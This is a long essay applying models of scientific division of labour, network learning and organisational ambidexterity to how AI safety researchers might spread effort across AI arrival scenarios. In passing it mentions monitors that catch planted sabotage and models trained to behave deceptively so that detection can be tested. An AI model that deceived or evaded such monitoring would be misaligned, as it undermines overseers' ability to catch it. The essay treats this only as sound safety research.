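In the models of Kitcher and Strevens, every scientist knows how many people work on each project and how each project's chance of success rises with its staff. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested how much the models' results depend on that knowledge being accurate. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project, each rewarded for marginal contribution. They scattered the scientists over a 35-by-35 surface, where distance represented a lack of communication, and let each one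 see only the colleagues within a certain radius. The scientists took turns choosing for ten rounds.

When all the scientists could see each other, the results matched Strevens's. When they could see only within a radius of 12, a little over a third of the surface, most chose the easier project, a severe misallocation for a field that size. When the radius was below 7, about an eighth of the surface, nobody worked on the harder project.

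The simulated scientists went wrong because they ignored everyone they couldn't see. They underestimated how crowded a project was, so they overestimated how much they would add to it. The same error occurs in the example with 100 researchers, even if they care only about the field's success. If each sees 30% of the others and ignores the rest, about 16 choose the short scenario instead of 40, and the overall result falls to 0.60. If they see 20% or less, they all choose the long scenario.

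Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that researchers can estimate how many people work on each approach by extrapolating from the colleagues they know, because scientists mostly talk to people with similar interests and don't know how large their field is. A safety researcher whose friends all work on the early-arrival scenario could easily conclude that it is overcrowded and leave it when it needs more people. AI safety is small enough that somebody could probably count its researchers, but Ord's uncertainty about the field's overall bet suggests that nobody has a good count by scenario.

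Muldoon and Weisberg also question whether scientists could agree about each project's chance of success. They argue that phlogiston chemistry never had any chance of explaining chemical reactions, so a figure such as 25% can only describe what people would bet, and people bet differently. In another set of simulations, scientists could all see the whole field but disagreed about how easy the projects were. The true values were 0.02 for the harder project and 0.03 for the easier one. When the standard deviation of scientists' estimates around these values was 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02, the share of scientists on the wrong project was 1%, 2.5% or 7%, respectively. When Muldoon and Weisberg made the easier project twice as easy, the highest share rose to nearly 12%.

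The extra people nearly always went to the easier project, but in a field of only 50, about 17% wrongly went to the harder one. Combining disagreement with slightly restricted vision made the misallocation worse than either did alone. With very restricted vision, the two errors partly offset each other, because some scientists mistakenly thought the harder project was easy.

Disagreement seems much less damaging than ignorance of what others are doing. If 7 of the 40 specialists in the short scenario in the 100-researcher example moved to the long scenario, the field's chance of success would fall only from 0.640 to 0.636. Disagreement can even help. Suppose the right probability for the short scenario is 0.4, but half the researchers think it is 0.6 and half think it is 0.2. Those who want credit will split 50/50 and have a 0.632 chance of success, slightly better than the 0.626 they would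 have if they all knew the right probability.

Muldoon and Weisberg expect the priority rule to make crowding worse. The rule favours the project most likely to succeed, which already attracts too many people when information is poor, so the other project may have nobody working on it. They conclude that Strevens hasn't shown the rule to be desirable for real science. They don't reject Kitcher's broader point that self-interest can lead a community to hedge.

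Another limitation, raised in *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014), is that Kitcher and Strevens take rival theories as given, although scientists have to create new theories with the same labour they use to develop old ones. In AI safety, nobody can win credit by moving to a scenario that no one has described. Someone has to spend time identifying neglected scenarios, and may get little credit for it if those scenarios don't occur.

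### Who gets credit for AI safety?

Kitcher assumes that scientists can recognise a correct answer when they have one, but AI safety researchers may never know whether theirs was correct. If powerful AI arrives and nothing terrible happens, the researchers' work may have prevented a disaster, or alignment may have been easy all along. If powerful AI causes human extinction, no prize can be awarded.

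Journals, employers and grant-makers therefore have to reward things they can observe now. Other sciences do this too, with mixed results. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects to Strevens's account because scientists usually get credit when they publish, before anyone has repeated the work. He cites a large psychology project in which only about 39% of published findings held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The biotechnology company Amgen could reproduce just 11% of 53 landmark cancer papers, and the papers that failed had about as many citations as those that didn't. Similarly, researchers can win citations and jobs for a paper on monitoring today's AI models years before anyone finds out whether the method works on much more capable systems.

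Giving researchers credit when they publish probably favours preparing for advanced AI to arrive early, because experiments on current models produce papers sooner than founding a new field does. In Kitcher's model, researchers compete for a single prize, so each one's expected credit falls as a topic gets crowded. Credit for publications may fall more slowly, because many people can publish papers on the same topic and cite one another. In that case, ambition gives researchers much less reason to spread out.

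Credit for actual success pushes researchers towards scenarios in which transformative AI arrives late, because much of the value of credit lies in what it brings later, such as a permanent job, good students and larger grants. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, a researcher who helped it go well may have little use for these. In the 100-researcher example, nobody works on the short scenario if credit earned there is worth less than about two thirds as much to the winner as credit earned in the long one. There is no good evidence about which of these pressures is stronger. Ord's suspicion that the field is betting on early arrival fits a stronger pull towards the short scenario better, but researchers who expect AI to arrive soon would produce the same pattern.

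The largest prize is survival, and everybody shares it, including people who worked on the wrong scenario. A researcher who cares mainly about surviving therefore doesn't need to be the one who picked the right scenario. If she and her colleagues can see what the others are doing, they will reach the 40/60 split. However, she also survives if she does nothing and her colleagues succeed. In the example, one more researcher at the best split raises the chance of success by only about 0.36 percentage points. A purely selfish person might not think that worth a career, so the shared prize works best as an incentive for people who also care about everyone else's survival.

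### Good work for a scenario that doesn't happen

Most researchers who commit to a scenario will pick one that doesn't come true. Under the priority rule as Strevens defines it, they get no credit, because the rule rewards achievement, not effort or talent. A brilliant plan for an AI emergency in 2029 achieves very little if the emergency never happens.

This might not change how people divide themselves if they care only about average credit, but most people need some credit to stay employed. Suppose a successful group divides the prize equally and the value of a share rises with its square root, so that four times the credit is worth only twice as much. A researcher then cares more about getting any credit at all and less about the larger shares in a small group. At the 26/74 split, the long scenario is now worth about 70% more to her than the short one. The short specialists switch until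 all 100 researchers are on the long scenario, and the field is back at 0.52. Kitcher's version avoids this by giving the whole prize to one person, since caution doesn't change how anyone ranks two chances of the same prize, but few people could plan a career around a 0.6% chance of recognition.

The field could instead reward work that would have succeeded if its scenario had come true. With equal sharing within each scenario, researchers would divide 50/50 and the field's chance of success would be 0.632, again slightly better than with Kitcher's egoists. But researchers would no longer have any reason to care how likely a scenario is. If someone proposed a third scenario with a probability of 1%, taken from the long scenario's, it would attract a third of the researchers, and the field's chance of success would drop to 0.49. Whoever hands out the credit would have to consider how plausible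 the scenario was when the work began.

That judgement depends partly on when people make it. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) compares reviewing proposals with reviewing finished results. A researcher with unusual beliefs can win credit for a finished study by surprising her colleagues, but her proposal has to appeal to reviewers who don't share those beliefs yet. Most researchers need their projects to survive both kinds of review. Someone preparing for an unpopular scenario is in a worse position, because the event that would surprise the reviewers may be ten years away or never happen. She needs results they can judge in the meantime.

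The two kinds of failure also become visible at different times. If AI hasn't transformed the world by 2032, it will be clear that the people who prepared for 2029 were early, but it will be too soon to judge those preparing for 2045. Unless employers remember that a good bet can lose, the next generation of researchers may avoid early scenarios, even if the chance of transformative AI arriving within the following few years is as high as ever.

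Researchers can test some of the work before its scenario occurs. The engineer in Ord's volcano town can hold an evacuation drill while the volcano is quiet, and her employer can reward her for how well it goes. Researchers can likewise train a model to behave deceptively and see whether a monitoring method detects the deception. A drill for a treaty between rival governments would be less convincing, because the participants would know nothing was at stake. It might not be possible to test a new theory of what makes an AI system trustworthy in a comparable way until someone builds the kind of system it describes.

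## When stubborn researchers help a community learn

In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, scientists know from the start how likely each approach is to work. Real researchers usually have to find out by trying, and if everyone drops an approach, it produces no new results that could show this was a mistake. A community might therefore do better if some of its members keep working on an approach after the evidence has turned against it. Most research on this question consists of computer simulations.

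The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) used two economists' model of learning to study how scientists share results. He found that a community is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about what their colleagues have found, though it also takes longer to reach the right answer. In 2010 he extended the model to include stubborn scientists.

### One unlucky round

In the simpler version, each scientist can use either of two methods. Everyone knows that the old method succeeds half the time. The new method succeeds either slightly more often or slightly less often, and nobody knows which. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better. In each round, those who think it is probably better use it a fixed number of times, and the rest use the old one. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues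 they are connected to.

Nobody in the model uses a method just to learn about it. Zollman thinks this is fairly realistic, because employers and journals reward scientists for present successes. Each scientist would also rather leave unpromising experiments to somebody else, since she learns as much from a colleague's results as from her own. Using the old method reveals nothing about the new one, so if every scientist comes to favour the old method at the same time, they never learn anything more about the new one.

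A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Six researchers are considering a new way of monitoring AI models. It really catches 60% of planted sabotage attempts, compared with 50% for the old way, but as far as they know it might catch only 40%. Their degrees of belief that it is better are 40%, 45%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 80%. The four who are above 50% each test it on ten attempts. They are unlucky and catch only 18 of the 40. (The chance of a result that bad or worse is about 4%.)

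Each success multiplies by a factor of 1.5 the odds that the new method is better, because 60% is 1.5 times 40%, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Four more failures than successes divide the odds by 1.5⁴, or about five. If all six researchers see all the results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence that the new method is better falls from 80% to 44%, so nobody tests it again, even though it is better.

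Now suppose the six form a ring, and each sees only her own results and those of the two people next to her. The most optimistic researcher caught 5 out of 10, and both her neighbours were using the old method. These results give her no reason to change her mind, so she stays at 80% and keeps testing. She would give up only if she saw at least four more failures than successes, and the chance of that ever happening is at most (0.4/0.6)⁴, or about 20%. As her results improve, her neighbours see them and may switch to the new method.

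### Few connections or strong opinions

In the 2010 version, the two methods can have any success rate. A scientist's starting opinion about a method works as though she had already seen α successes and β failures. After s successes in n real attempts, her estimate of its success rate is

(α + s) / (α + β + n)

Zollman gave each scientist random values of α and β between 0 and 4 for each method. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 attempts, and the true success rates of the two methods differed by only 0.1 percentage points. After 10,000 rounds, he checked whether everybody had settled on the better method. Scientists in a ring did so most often, followed by those in a ring with one extra person in the middle, connected to everyone. Scientists who could all see each other's results did so least often. He also tried every possible network of up to six people, and the networks with more connections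 did worse on average.

He then made the scientists more stubborn by drawing α and β from a much wider range, up to 7,000. Suppose two researchers both start with an estimate of 50%, one with α and β of 2 and the other with α and β of 3,500. Both then see 480 successes in 1,000 attempts. The first lowers her estimate to 48.0%, but the second only to 49.75%. The second researcher needs many more experiments to give up on a method after unlucky results.

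With scientists this stubborn, the order of the networks reversed. The fully connected network was now by far the best of the three, because its members didn't give up too early and eventually saw enough results to change their minds. Scientists in the ring saw too few results, and many ring communities still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as a failure. Isolation and stubbornness each keep several approaches in use for a while, but together they can keep a bad approach in use almost indefinitely. A community benefits from "transient diversity", a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends.

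It also matters whether a stubborn researcher is optimistic or pessimistic about a method. A researcher who is stubbornly convinced that the new monitoring method is useless will never test it, so she can't show that it works. The community needs somebody who is stubbornly optimistic about the method, but it can't tell in advance which neglected methods deserve that persistence.

### Close calls and scarce data

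Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner re-ran the simulations with a much wider range of settings for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2016). They found that sparse communication helps only when the two methods are almost equally good, the community is small and each experiment produces little data. In a network of six with experiments of 1,000 attempts, the ring's advantage fell to about 2% when the methods differed by one percentage point, and effectively disappeared when they differed by three.

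The size of the random variation explains why. In 1,000 attempts at a success rate of about 50%, luck typically moves the number of successes up or down by about 16. In Zollman's model, the better method produces one extra success per 1,000 attempts, so a single comparison favours the wrong method almost half the time. If the better method produces 30 extra successes, the comparison is wrong only about 9% of the time, and few researchers need protection from bad luck.

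In larger communities, isolation makes finding the better method only slightly more likely and slows learning a great deal. With 100 scientists and Zollman's tiny difference between the methods, the fully connected network found the better one in 99.12% of runs and the ring found it in all of them. But the connected network took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977. If a round lasted a month, that would be less than two years compared with about 165. The extra 0.88 percentage points would come too late for researchers who expect transformative AI within ten years.

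AI safety researchers can't easily tell which of these situations they are in, because they would need to know how much better one method is than another, which is what they are trying to find out. Some of their work probably isn't the difficult kind, since a team can run a monitoring method thousands of times on today's models. Work on a theory of what makes an AI system trustworthy is much more like Zollman's case, because it produces few clear results and the field is small. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that withholding data from some members does the most harm in a community that has little data to begin with. They conclude that reducing communication is a poor recommendation in almost every situation.

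They suggest letting researchers test methods they don't currently believe are best. In a 2015 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, scientists mostly used whichever method had the better record, but sometimes deliberately used the other. The sparse network performed better when they did so 5% of the time, while the fully connected one performed better at 35%. However, this difference also shrank when Rosenstock and colleagues made the better method easier to recognise.

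Zollman (2025) is similarly cautious in a survey of the subject, describing the relationship between networks and beliefs as quite complex, with a few general lessons.

### The ulcer example

Zollman illustrated his model with the history of stomach ulcers. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers on acid. A competing theory was that bacteria caused them, but in 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. He had used an unsuitable stain. According to the usual account, his study was so widely read and convincing that researchers dropped the bacterial theory for decades. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium was the main cause. If fewer people had heard of Palmer's result, or if more of them had been too stubborn to accept it, patients might have had antibiotics much sooner.

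Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether researchers had been pursuing the bacterial theory before Palmer. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and just one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word based on it. Researchers seem to have almost entirely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer, so he can't have been the main reason they did.

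The search covered only one database and one language, and it may have missed many papers from the period. But the finding matters because this was the best historical example of a community going wrong by sharing information too well. Radomski and colleagues doubt that another example will be easy to find. When someone publishes a striking negative result, scientists usually split into camps and argue about it. Wide circulation also gives more people the chance to spot a mistake. In this case, two researchers had already pointed out the problem with the stain, and Palmer cited them.

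The simulations have little other contact with data. Pesonen notes in *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems* that nobody has calibrated the current models against real scientific communities or tested their predictions, and argues that they are mainly useful for giving people new ways of thinking about how science works. The models show that a community of sensible people can lose a good idea through bad luck, but they are little help in estimating how often this happens.

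### Followers and mavericks

Choosing between two methods is a very simple version of research. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists exploring thousands of possible approaches to one topic, arranged on a 101-by-101 grid with similar approaches close together. The height of each square represents the importance of what scientists can learn from that approach. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but there are two hills. Scientists start at random places on the flat ground and can't see the hills until they reach them.

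Each scientist follows one of three rules. "Controls" ignore everyone else, keep going while the ground rises and turn in a random direction when it falls. "Followers" check the eight surrounding squares and move to a better one that somebody has already visited, if there is one. "Mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited, and turn back when their results get worse.

Groups of ten followers never found both peaks, and groups of 200 did so in only 12% of runs. Many followers circled on flat ground, following their own trails or one another's. Groups of ten mavericks found both peaks 99% of the time, after 80 steps on average. Mavericks also explored more of the hills. A group of 400 visited 90% of the worthwhile squares within 200 steps, while 400 followers had visited only 17% after 1,000.

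Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the followers' figure from 17% to 28%, partly because the mavericks' trails led some followers to the hills. Groups of only mavericks did better still, so these results alone don't show that a community needs both types. Weisberg and Muldoon recommend a mixture because they think being a maverick takes more resources, since a follower can borrow other people's techniques and equipment. But the simulation doesn't include those resources, so it can't show what the mixture should be.

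Six years later, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors in the original code for two of the three rules. The most striking error affected the controls, who stood still 98% of the time on flat ground. Alexander and his co-authors also tried some very simple rules. Scientists who walked in a straight line and ignored the hills did better than the controls, and scientists who wandered randomly until they reached a hill and then climbed it did better still.

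| Rule followed by ten scientists | Runs that found both peaks | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Controls, as originally simulated | 95% | 6,075 |
| Walk in a straight line | 99.8% | 1,855 |
| Wander randomly, then climb | 98.9% | 249 |
| Mavericks, as originally simulated | 99% | 80 |
| Followers, as originally simulated | 0% | – |

The mavericks are still the fastest in the table, but they are only about three times as fast as the random wanderers, compared with 76 times as fast as someone working alone. The threefold figure is rough, because the wanderers could tell which way was uphill without trying it. Alexander and colleagues also simulated more rugged landscapes, where small changes to an approach can greatly alter its value. Learning from others helped there only in particular circumstances, and scientists might be unable to tell whether those circumstances held.

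Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, used an extended version of the landscape and reached a conclusion much like Rosenstock's. Learning from others and having a variety of research styles helped only when the problem was hard enough.

### Explorers and extractors

Johanna Thoma thought the followers were unrealistic because they spent so much time repeating other people's work, which scientists are not rewarded for. In *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science* (Thoma 2013), everyone tries to avoid repetition. "Explorers" look for approaches as different as possible from what others have done, and "extractors" look for untried approaches close to the best discovery they know about. This is closer to how researchers actually differ. After someone publishes a promising way to detect deception in AI models, an extractor tries it on another kind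 of deception, while an explorer looks for something unrelated.

The results depended on how far scientists could see and move. When they could move only to a neighbouring square, groups of 40 explorers did best for a long time. After 150 rounds they had found 67% of everything worth finding, compared with 60% for an equal mixture and 30% for extractors alone. The explorers left long trails of used squares, which trapped extractors who couldn't step over them.

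When scientists could see and move up to ten squares away, mixed groups clearly did best. After 50 rounds, a group with 40% explorers had found 42% of the total value, compared with 25% for extractors alone and 20% for explorers alone. The explorers found the hills, and the extractors then searched them thoroughly. Thoma suggests treating a round as about a month, which would make 50 rounds a little over four years.

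When scientists could move anywhere on the grid, mixed groups still did best, but every group became slower. The extractors all moved to the highest hill anyone had found and abandoned the other. In that version, knowing a little less about distant work helped because it stopped everyone from chasing the same success.

The published version of the argument, *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma 2015), still holds that dividing the work helps only if scientists aren't too inflexible in choosing new topics or too ignorant of work unlike their own. Technical AI safety researchers probably meet this condition among themselves. Someone who tests monitoring methods can learn a related way of evaluating models in a few months. She would find it much harder to take up a promising idea about treaty inspections, so an explorer who found one might have nobody to follow it up.

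Thoma also found that at medium range, explorers made less valuable discoveries per move than extractors, except for a short period early on. The group needed explorers, but a scientist who cared only about her own discoveries would choose to be an extractor. Thoma thinks extra rewards for novelty could make up the difference. Here too, the credit scientists receive has to differ from the value of what they personally find.

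### When researchers want different things

In all these models, scientists agree about how good a result is once they have seen it, but researchers committed to different AI scenarios often won't. Suppose someone develops a safety method that works well but takes six years to build into a new model. Even if they agree on every fact about the method, a colleague preparing for 2029 will think it worthless, while one preparing for 2040 may think it the best idea in years.

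Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, simulated communities like this. In their model, an approach is a series of yes-or-no design choices, and its score is the average of the choices' scores. A choice's score can depend on several others, which makes some problems harder than others. The scientists may all agree on how to score an item or may split into groups with different opinions, and Michelini and Osorio varied how often they disagreed. In each round, a scientist changes one part of her approach, keeps the change if she likes the result better, and then learns from what others have tried.

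These communities did much better when scientists shared every approach they had explored, including those they had rejected, because an approach that fails one scientist's standards can meet another's. Under certain conditions, a community with moderate disagreement ended up more satisfied than one in which everyone had the same standards.

The history of photosynthesis research illustrates this. Justus von Liebig published a model in 1843 because he wanted to improve crops, and Adolf Baeyer published another in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Later scientists with other aims adapted parts of earlier models.

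But Michelini and Osorio measure success by how satisfied each scientist is with her own approach. That makes sense when people legitimately want different things, such as a climate scientist who needs a regional forecast and another who needs a global average. It makes less sense when everyone needs to get the same fact right. Two researchers may both be satisfied with a monitoring method that misses a dangerous model.

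In a field that hedges across scenarios, researchers should publish methods that failed for reasons specific to one scenario, and explain those reasons. A colleague planning for a later date learns much more from "too slow to help before 2030" than from "didn't work". Publishing these failures takes little effort and counters the habit of talking mainly to people who share one's assumptions.

### An arrival date happens only once

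The scientists in Zollman's model can try a method a thousand times, count the successes and try it again. Nobody can do this with the arrival of transformative AI, which will happen only once, whether early or late. A researcher who spends five years preparing for late arrival doesn't learn from her preparations whether AI will arrive late, and her work doesn't make late arrival more likely.

That removes the main reason for stubbornness in these models, which is that evidence about a monitoring method stops coming in if everyone drops it. Evidence about arrival dates would keep coming in even if everyone dropped the late-arrival scenario, because forecasters and evaluation groups such as METR keep measuring how fast AI is improving. A researcher who refuses to lower her probability for late arrival therefore keeps no experiment going and ignores evidence that everybody else can see.

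When the field abandons a scenario, it loses time, since slow projects that restart late may not finish before AI arrives. The field can protect against this by keeping some people on those projects, and they can do the work while agreeing with everyone else about how likely the scenario is.

People with stubborn beliefs about when AI will arrive might still end up working on a neglected scenario by accident, much as disagreement about the odds helped to spread out Kitcher's credit-seekers. That changes who works on which scenario, but it doesn't teach the community anything about arrival dates. The community also can't count on having the right number of stubborn people in each scenario.

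The right end point also differs. Researchers comparing two monitoring methods for the same use should eventually settle on the better one or a combination. Those preparing for two possible dates should move between them as the probabilities change, and shouldn't converge just because years have passed. In the earlier example with 100 researchers, some should work on each scenario until one is more than about seven times as likely as the other.

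Some assumptions about AI fall between these two cases. Researchers can repeatedly test whether today's methods stop today's models from deceiving people, and the results are evidence about how hard alignment is. But the first model that is much more capable than its supervisors may behave in ways that no earlier test captured. Scenarios about government responses are different because campaigning for a treaty can make one more likely. Someone who commits to that scenario may learn from early negotiations whether governments are interested, and may also change how interested they are.

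A researcher can learn other things by committing to a scenario. If she prepares for early arrival by working inside an AI company, she may see AI systems taking over research tasks before outsiders do. And anyone who works on a scenario for a year finds out how much can be done about it, which is part of what she needs to compare it with others. These are good reasons to have a few people work on a scenario that currently looks hopeless, and to report what they find, since the rest of the field can't learn it from forecasts.

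### Testing a method one doubts

For methods, the models support a more modest kind of stubbornness than Zollman's scientists had. In the earlier example, six researchers all saw 18 successes out of 40 and gave up on the better monitoring method. If one of them had agreed beforehand to keep testing it for a fixed period, whatever she came to believe, each further set of ten attempts would have given, on average, two more successes than failures, because the method catches 60% of attempts. Two sets would usually be about enough to cancel out the bad start, and her colleagues would see the results and reconsider.

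She wouldn't have to hide anything from the others or hold an opinion the evidence didn't support. After the first round, she could agree that the new method is probably worse and keep testing it anyway. In the long run, this protects the community at least as well as isolation or dogmatism, because somebody is always producing the missing evidence and everyone sees it. It also shows that someone can commit to a possibility without believing it is likely. However, a tester who spends years on one method will need to watch for the effect that work can have on her beliefs.

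She also needs a stopping point. If the new method really caught only 40%, five more sets of ten would typically leave ten more failures than successes. Combined with the first round, those results would leave even the most optimistic researcher with odds of about 70 to 1 against it. Committing to five more sets would therefore give the method a reasonable test while limiting the waste. A theory of what makes AI trustworthy would need a much longer commitment, because each result takes longer to get and is harder to interpret.

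None of the six has much reason to volunteer to test the method they all think is worse. If it is worse, the tester will have little to publish for the time she spent. Zollman's scientists leave the unpromising experiments to one another for the same reason, and Thoma's explorers are worse off than the colleagues who benefit from their discoveries. An employer with six researchers can ask one of them to do the tests and promise that her job won't depend on the results.

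## How organisations pursue two strategies at once

An employer who asks one of six researchers to keep testing a doubtful method is pursuing two strategies at once. The other five get better at what already works, while the sixth looks for something that might replace it. Companies have long had to do this, and management researchers have studied how well they do it.

Much of that research goes back to James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). March used "exploitation" to mean refining and carrying out what an organisation already knows how to do, and "exploration" to mean searching, experimenting and taking risks on new possibilities. An organisation that only explores ends up with many undeveloped ideas and little skill at anything, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a method that is adequate but far from the best. Exploration and exploitation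 compete for the same money and staff, so every organisation strikes some balance between them, often without deciding to.

March thought the balance tends to drift towards exploitation. A team that improves an existing product soon finds out whether the change worked. It also gains skill, which makes another improvement more attractive than trying something new. Exploration produces results later and less reliably. A team can become so good at an inferior method that a better one, which it has never practised, seems worse. AI safety researchers could drift this way whatever they think about timelines. Experiments on current models can give results quickly, and someone who has run fifty of them will find the next one much easier than starting on a theory.

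### Why slow learners help

March also simulated how an organisation and its members learn from each other. Fifty people start with a random opinion, or none, on each of 30 yes-or-no facts about the world. The organisation's official beliefs start out blank. In each period, a person who disagrees with the official view of a fact adopts it with a fixed probability. Meanwhile, the official beliefs move towards the majority opinion among members who are right about more facts than the organisation is. Nobody observes the facts directly, so knowledge improves only through copying.

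Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, right or wrong, and learning stops. Organisations ended up knowing the most if they learned quickly from their members and their members learned slowly from them. Suppose a new employee is right about something the organisation has wrong. If she has a 0.9 probability of adopting the official view in each period, the chance that she still disagrees after five periods is one in 100,000. If the probability is 0.1, the chance is 59%, so the organisation has much longer to learn from her.

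March then mixed fast learners (0.9) with slow ones (0.1). These organisations ended up knowing more than ones where everyone learned at the same average speed. Until everyone agreed, the slow learners contributed most of the gains from this variety, but the fast learners benefited most. March saw no obvious reason why anyone would choose to learn slowly while their colleagues learned fast. The researcher who volunteers to test the doubtful monitoring method has much the same problem.

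Slow learners also take longer to reach agreement. In the simulation, an organisation has little reason to want fast learners if only its final level of knowledge matters, but one with a deadline has more reason to want them because it can't wait to reach that level.

Agreement does more harm when the facts change. March ran a version of the simulation in which each fact had a 2% chance of flipping in each period. Beliefs that started out perfect and never changed would be right about only 56% of the facts after 50 periods, hardly better than guessing. Simulated organisations with a fixed membership learned for a while, but then their beliefs became less accurate as the facts changed. Replacing about 10% of the members in each period with people who held random opinions prevented this decline. The newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, but some of what they knew was new to the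 organisation. The benefit would be much smaller if the organisation hired people who already shared its views.

This is a reason not to talk a new recruit out of her unusual timelines in her first month. But the organisation in March's model can always tell which members are right more often than it is, and nobody can score people that way on their predictions of when transformative AI will arrive. An employer could score them on shorter forecasts, such as what AI models will be able to do next year, but someone who does well on those may still be wrong about 2040.

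### Separate units, divided weeks and taking turns

Management researchers call an organisation ambidextrous if it can exploit what it already does well while exploring alternatives. In structural ambidexterity, separate units do the two kinds of work and share the same senior managers. *The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) describes how the newspaper *USA Today* arrived at this design. In 1995, its president, Tom Curley, had a manager set up an online news service on a different floor, with staff from outside and its own way of working. The service made a small profit but grew slowly. The newspaper's executives saw it as a competitor and did little to help. It ran short of money and began to lose talented people.

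The head of the online service wanted to split it off completely, but Curley decided it needed closer ties to the newspaper. In 2000, he appointed a new head and added a television unit. The three units kept their own staff and cultures, but their leaders met every day to share stories, and executives' bonuses depended on growth across all three. Most people in such a company commit to one kind of work, and only a few at the top balance both. This arrangement is the closest counterpart to researchers who each commit to a scenario inside an institution that hedges.

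Gibson and Birkinshaw (2002), in *Contextual Determinants of Organizational Ambidexterity*, prefer having every employee pursue both strategies to splitting them between separate units. A salesperson, for example, decides whether to spend time on an existing customer or on a new one with a slightly different need. They think separate units duplicate work, coordinate poorly and lower morale among the people left to bring in the money. Managers can't order people to divide their time wisely, but they can encourage it by combining high standards and ambitious goals with support and trust. Too much emphasis on standards and goals burns people out, while too much on support and trust creates a "country club" where no work gets done.

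This is contextual ambidexterity, and it resembles a field in which everyone hedges. Gibson and Birkinshaw admit that it makes people's roles ambiguous and that current business typically crowds out new business. They cite research on manufacturing workers who switched between tasks within a single day. Someone who assembles cars and also thinks of better ways to assemble them uses much the same knowledge for both, so switching is probably easier for them than for someone who tests monitoring methods and also designs treaty inspections.

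An example in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization* suggests how the two designs might work together. A regional sales manager at a computer company noticed that a client needed software nobody was selling. Instead of passing the lead on, he wrote a business case for the software, and once the company approved it, he moved to developing the product full time. Freedom to look beyond his job helped him find the opportunity before he specialised. A safety researcher could likewise spend a few months looking across scenarios before committing to one. Ossenbrink, Hoppmann and Hoffmann (2019), in *Hybrid Ambidexterity*, study companies that combine separate units with this kind of individual freedom.

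An organisation can also alternate between exploring and exploiting, which is called sequential ambidexterity. Robert Duncan proposed in 1976 that companies use a loose structure while looking for innovations and a stricter one while putting them into practice. In a 2008 article, O'Reilly and Tushman accept that this can work if markets change slowly enough for a company to reorganise in time.

In AI safety, taking turns could mean that the whole field prepares for early arrival until 2030, then switches to late arrival if transformative AI hasn't come. An eight-year project started at the switch would finish in 2038 at the earliest. March's drift also gives reason to doubt that the field would switch on schedule, since by 2030 researchers would have spent years getting better at quick projects.

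### How well the designs work

O'Reilly and Tushman compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. They counted an attempt as a success if the product did well commercially or the company put what it had learned to practical use.

| Design | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Within the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Team drawn from several departments | 9 | None |
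| Independent team without management support | 4 | None |
| Separate unit with shared senior managers | 15 | More than 90% |

When companies used separate units with shared senior managers, the existing business nearly always held steady or improved, whereas it often declined under the other designs. Eight projects switched to separate units with shared senior managers partway through, and seven of them did substantially better afterwards. Three switched away from that design, and two of them did substantially worse.

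If 14 of the 15 separate units succeeded and only 2 of the other 20 attempts did, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million times. Bias is a more serious worry. O'Reilly and Tushman judged the results themselves, and several of the 35 attempts came from the same business units. The definition of the winning design also includes support from senior managers, who may well give more support to projects that already look promising. Ossenbrink and colleagues found initial evidence that managers choose a design according to how they see their company's capabilities and opportunities, so the companies that chose separation may already have differed from the others.

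The detailed stories are about two companies that succeeded, and the accounts don't entirely match. The 2004 article says Curley dismissed 40% of his executive team, while the 2008 one says he replaced five of his seven senior managers. The figures may count different people, but the difference matters for judging how painful the change would be.

*USA Today* and similar cases are commercial successes, but Tushman's group also published a more academic comparison. *Organizational Designs and Innovation Streams* followed 13 business units and 22 innovations over time and again found that the ambidextrous design worked best, though it isn't an independent check because it comes from the same group. The main exception in this research is new products that directly replace old ones, which existing departments handled just as well as separate units in the comparison of 35 attempts. Similarly,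 a better monitoring method that does the same job as the current one probably doesn't need its own team.

Gibson and Birkinshaw surveyed 4,234 people in 41 business units of ten multinational companies. They averaged the answers within each unit to measure how well its activities served the same goals and how quickly it could adapt. Units that combined the two qualities performed better, and units with high standards, ambitious goals, support and trust were more likely to combine them. But averaging leaves only 41 units to compare, and employees may have described their unit more favourably because it was successful.

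The survey is also weak evidence that individuals should divide their time. A unit could get a high average because everybody does both kinds of work, or because half the staff do one and half the other. *Organizational Ambidexterity* (Raisch, Birkinshaw and colleagues, 2009) still treated whether ambidexterity belongs to individuals or to organisations as an open question. None of these studies measured how much one person's output falls when she splits her week, which the exponent in the 100-researcher example represents.

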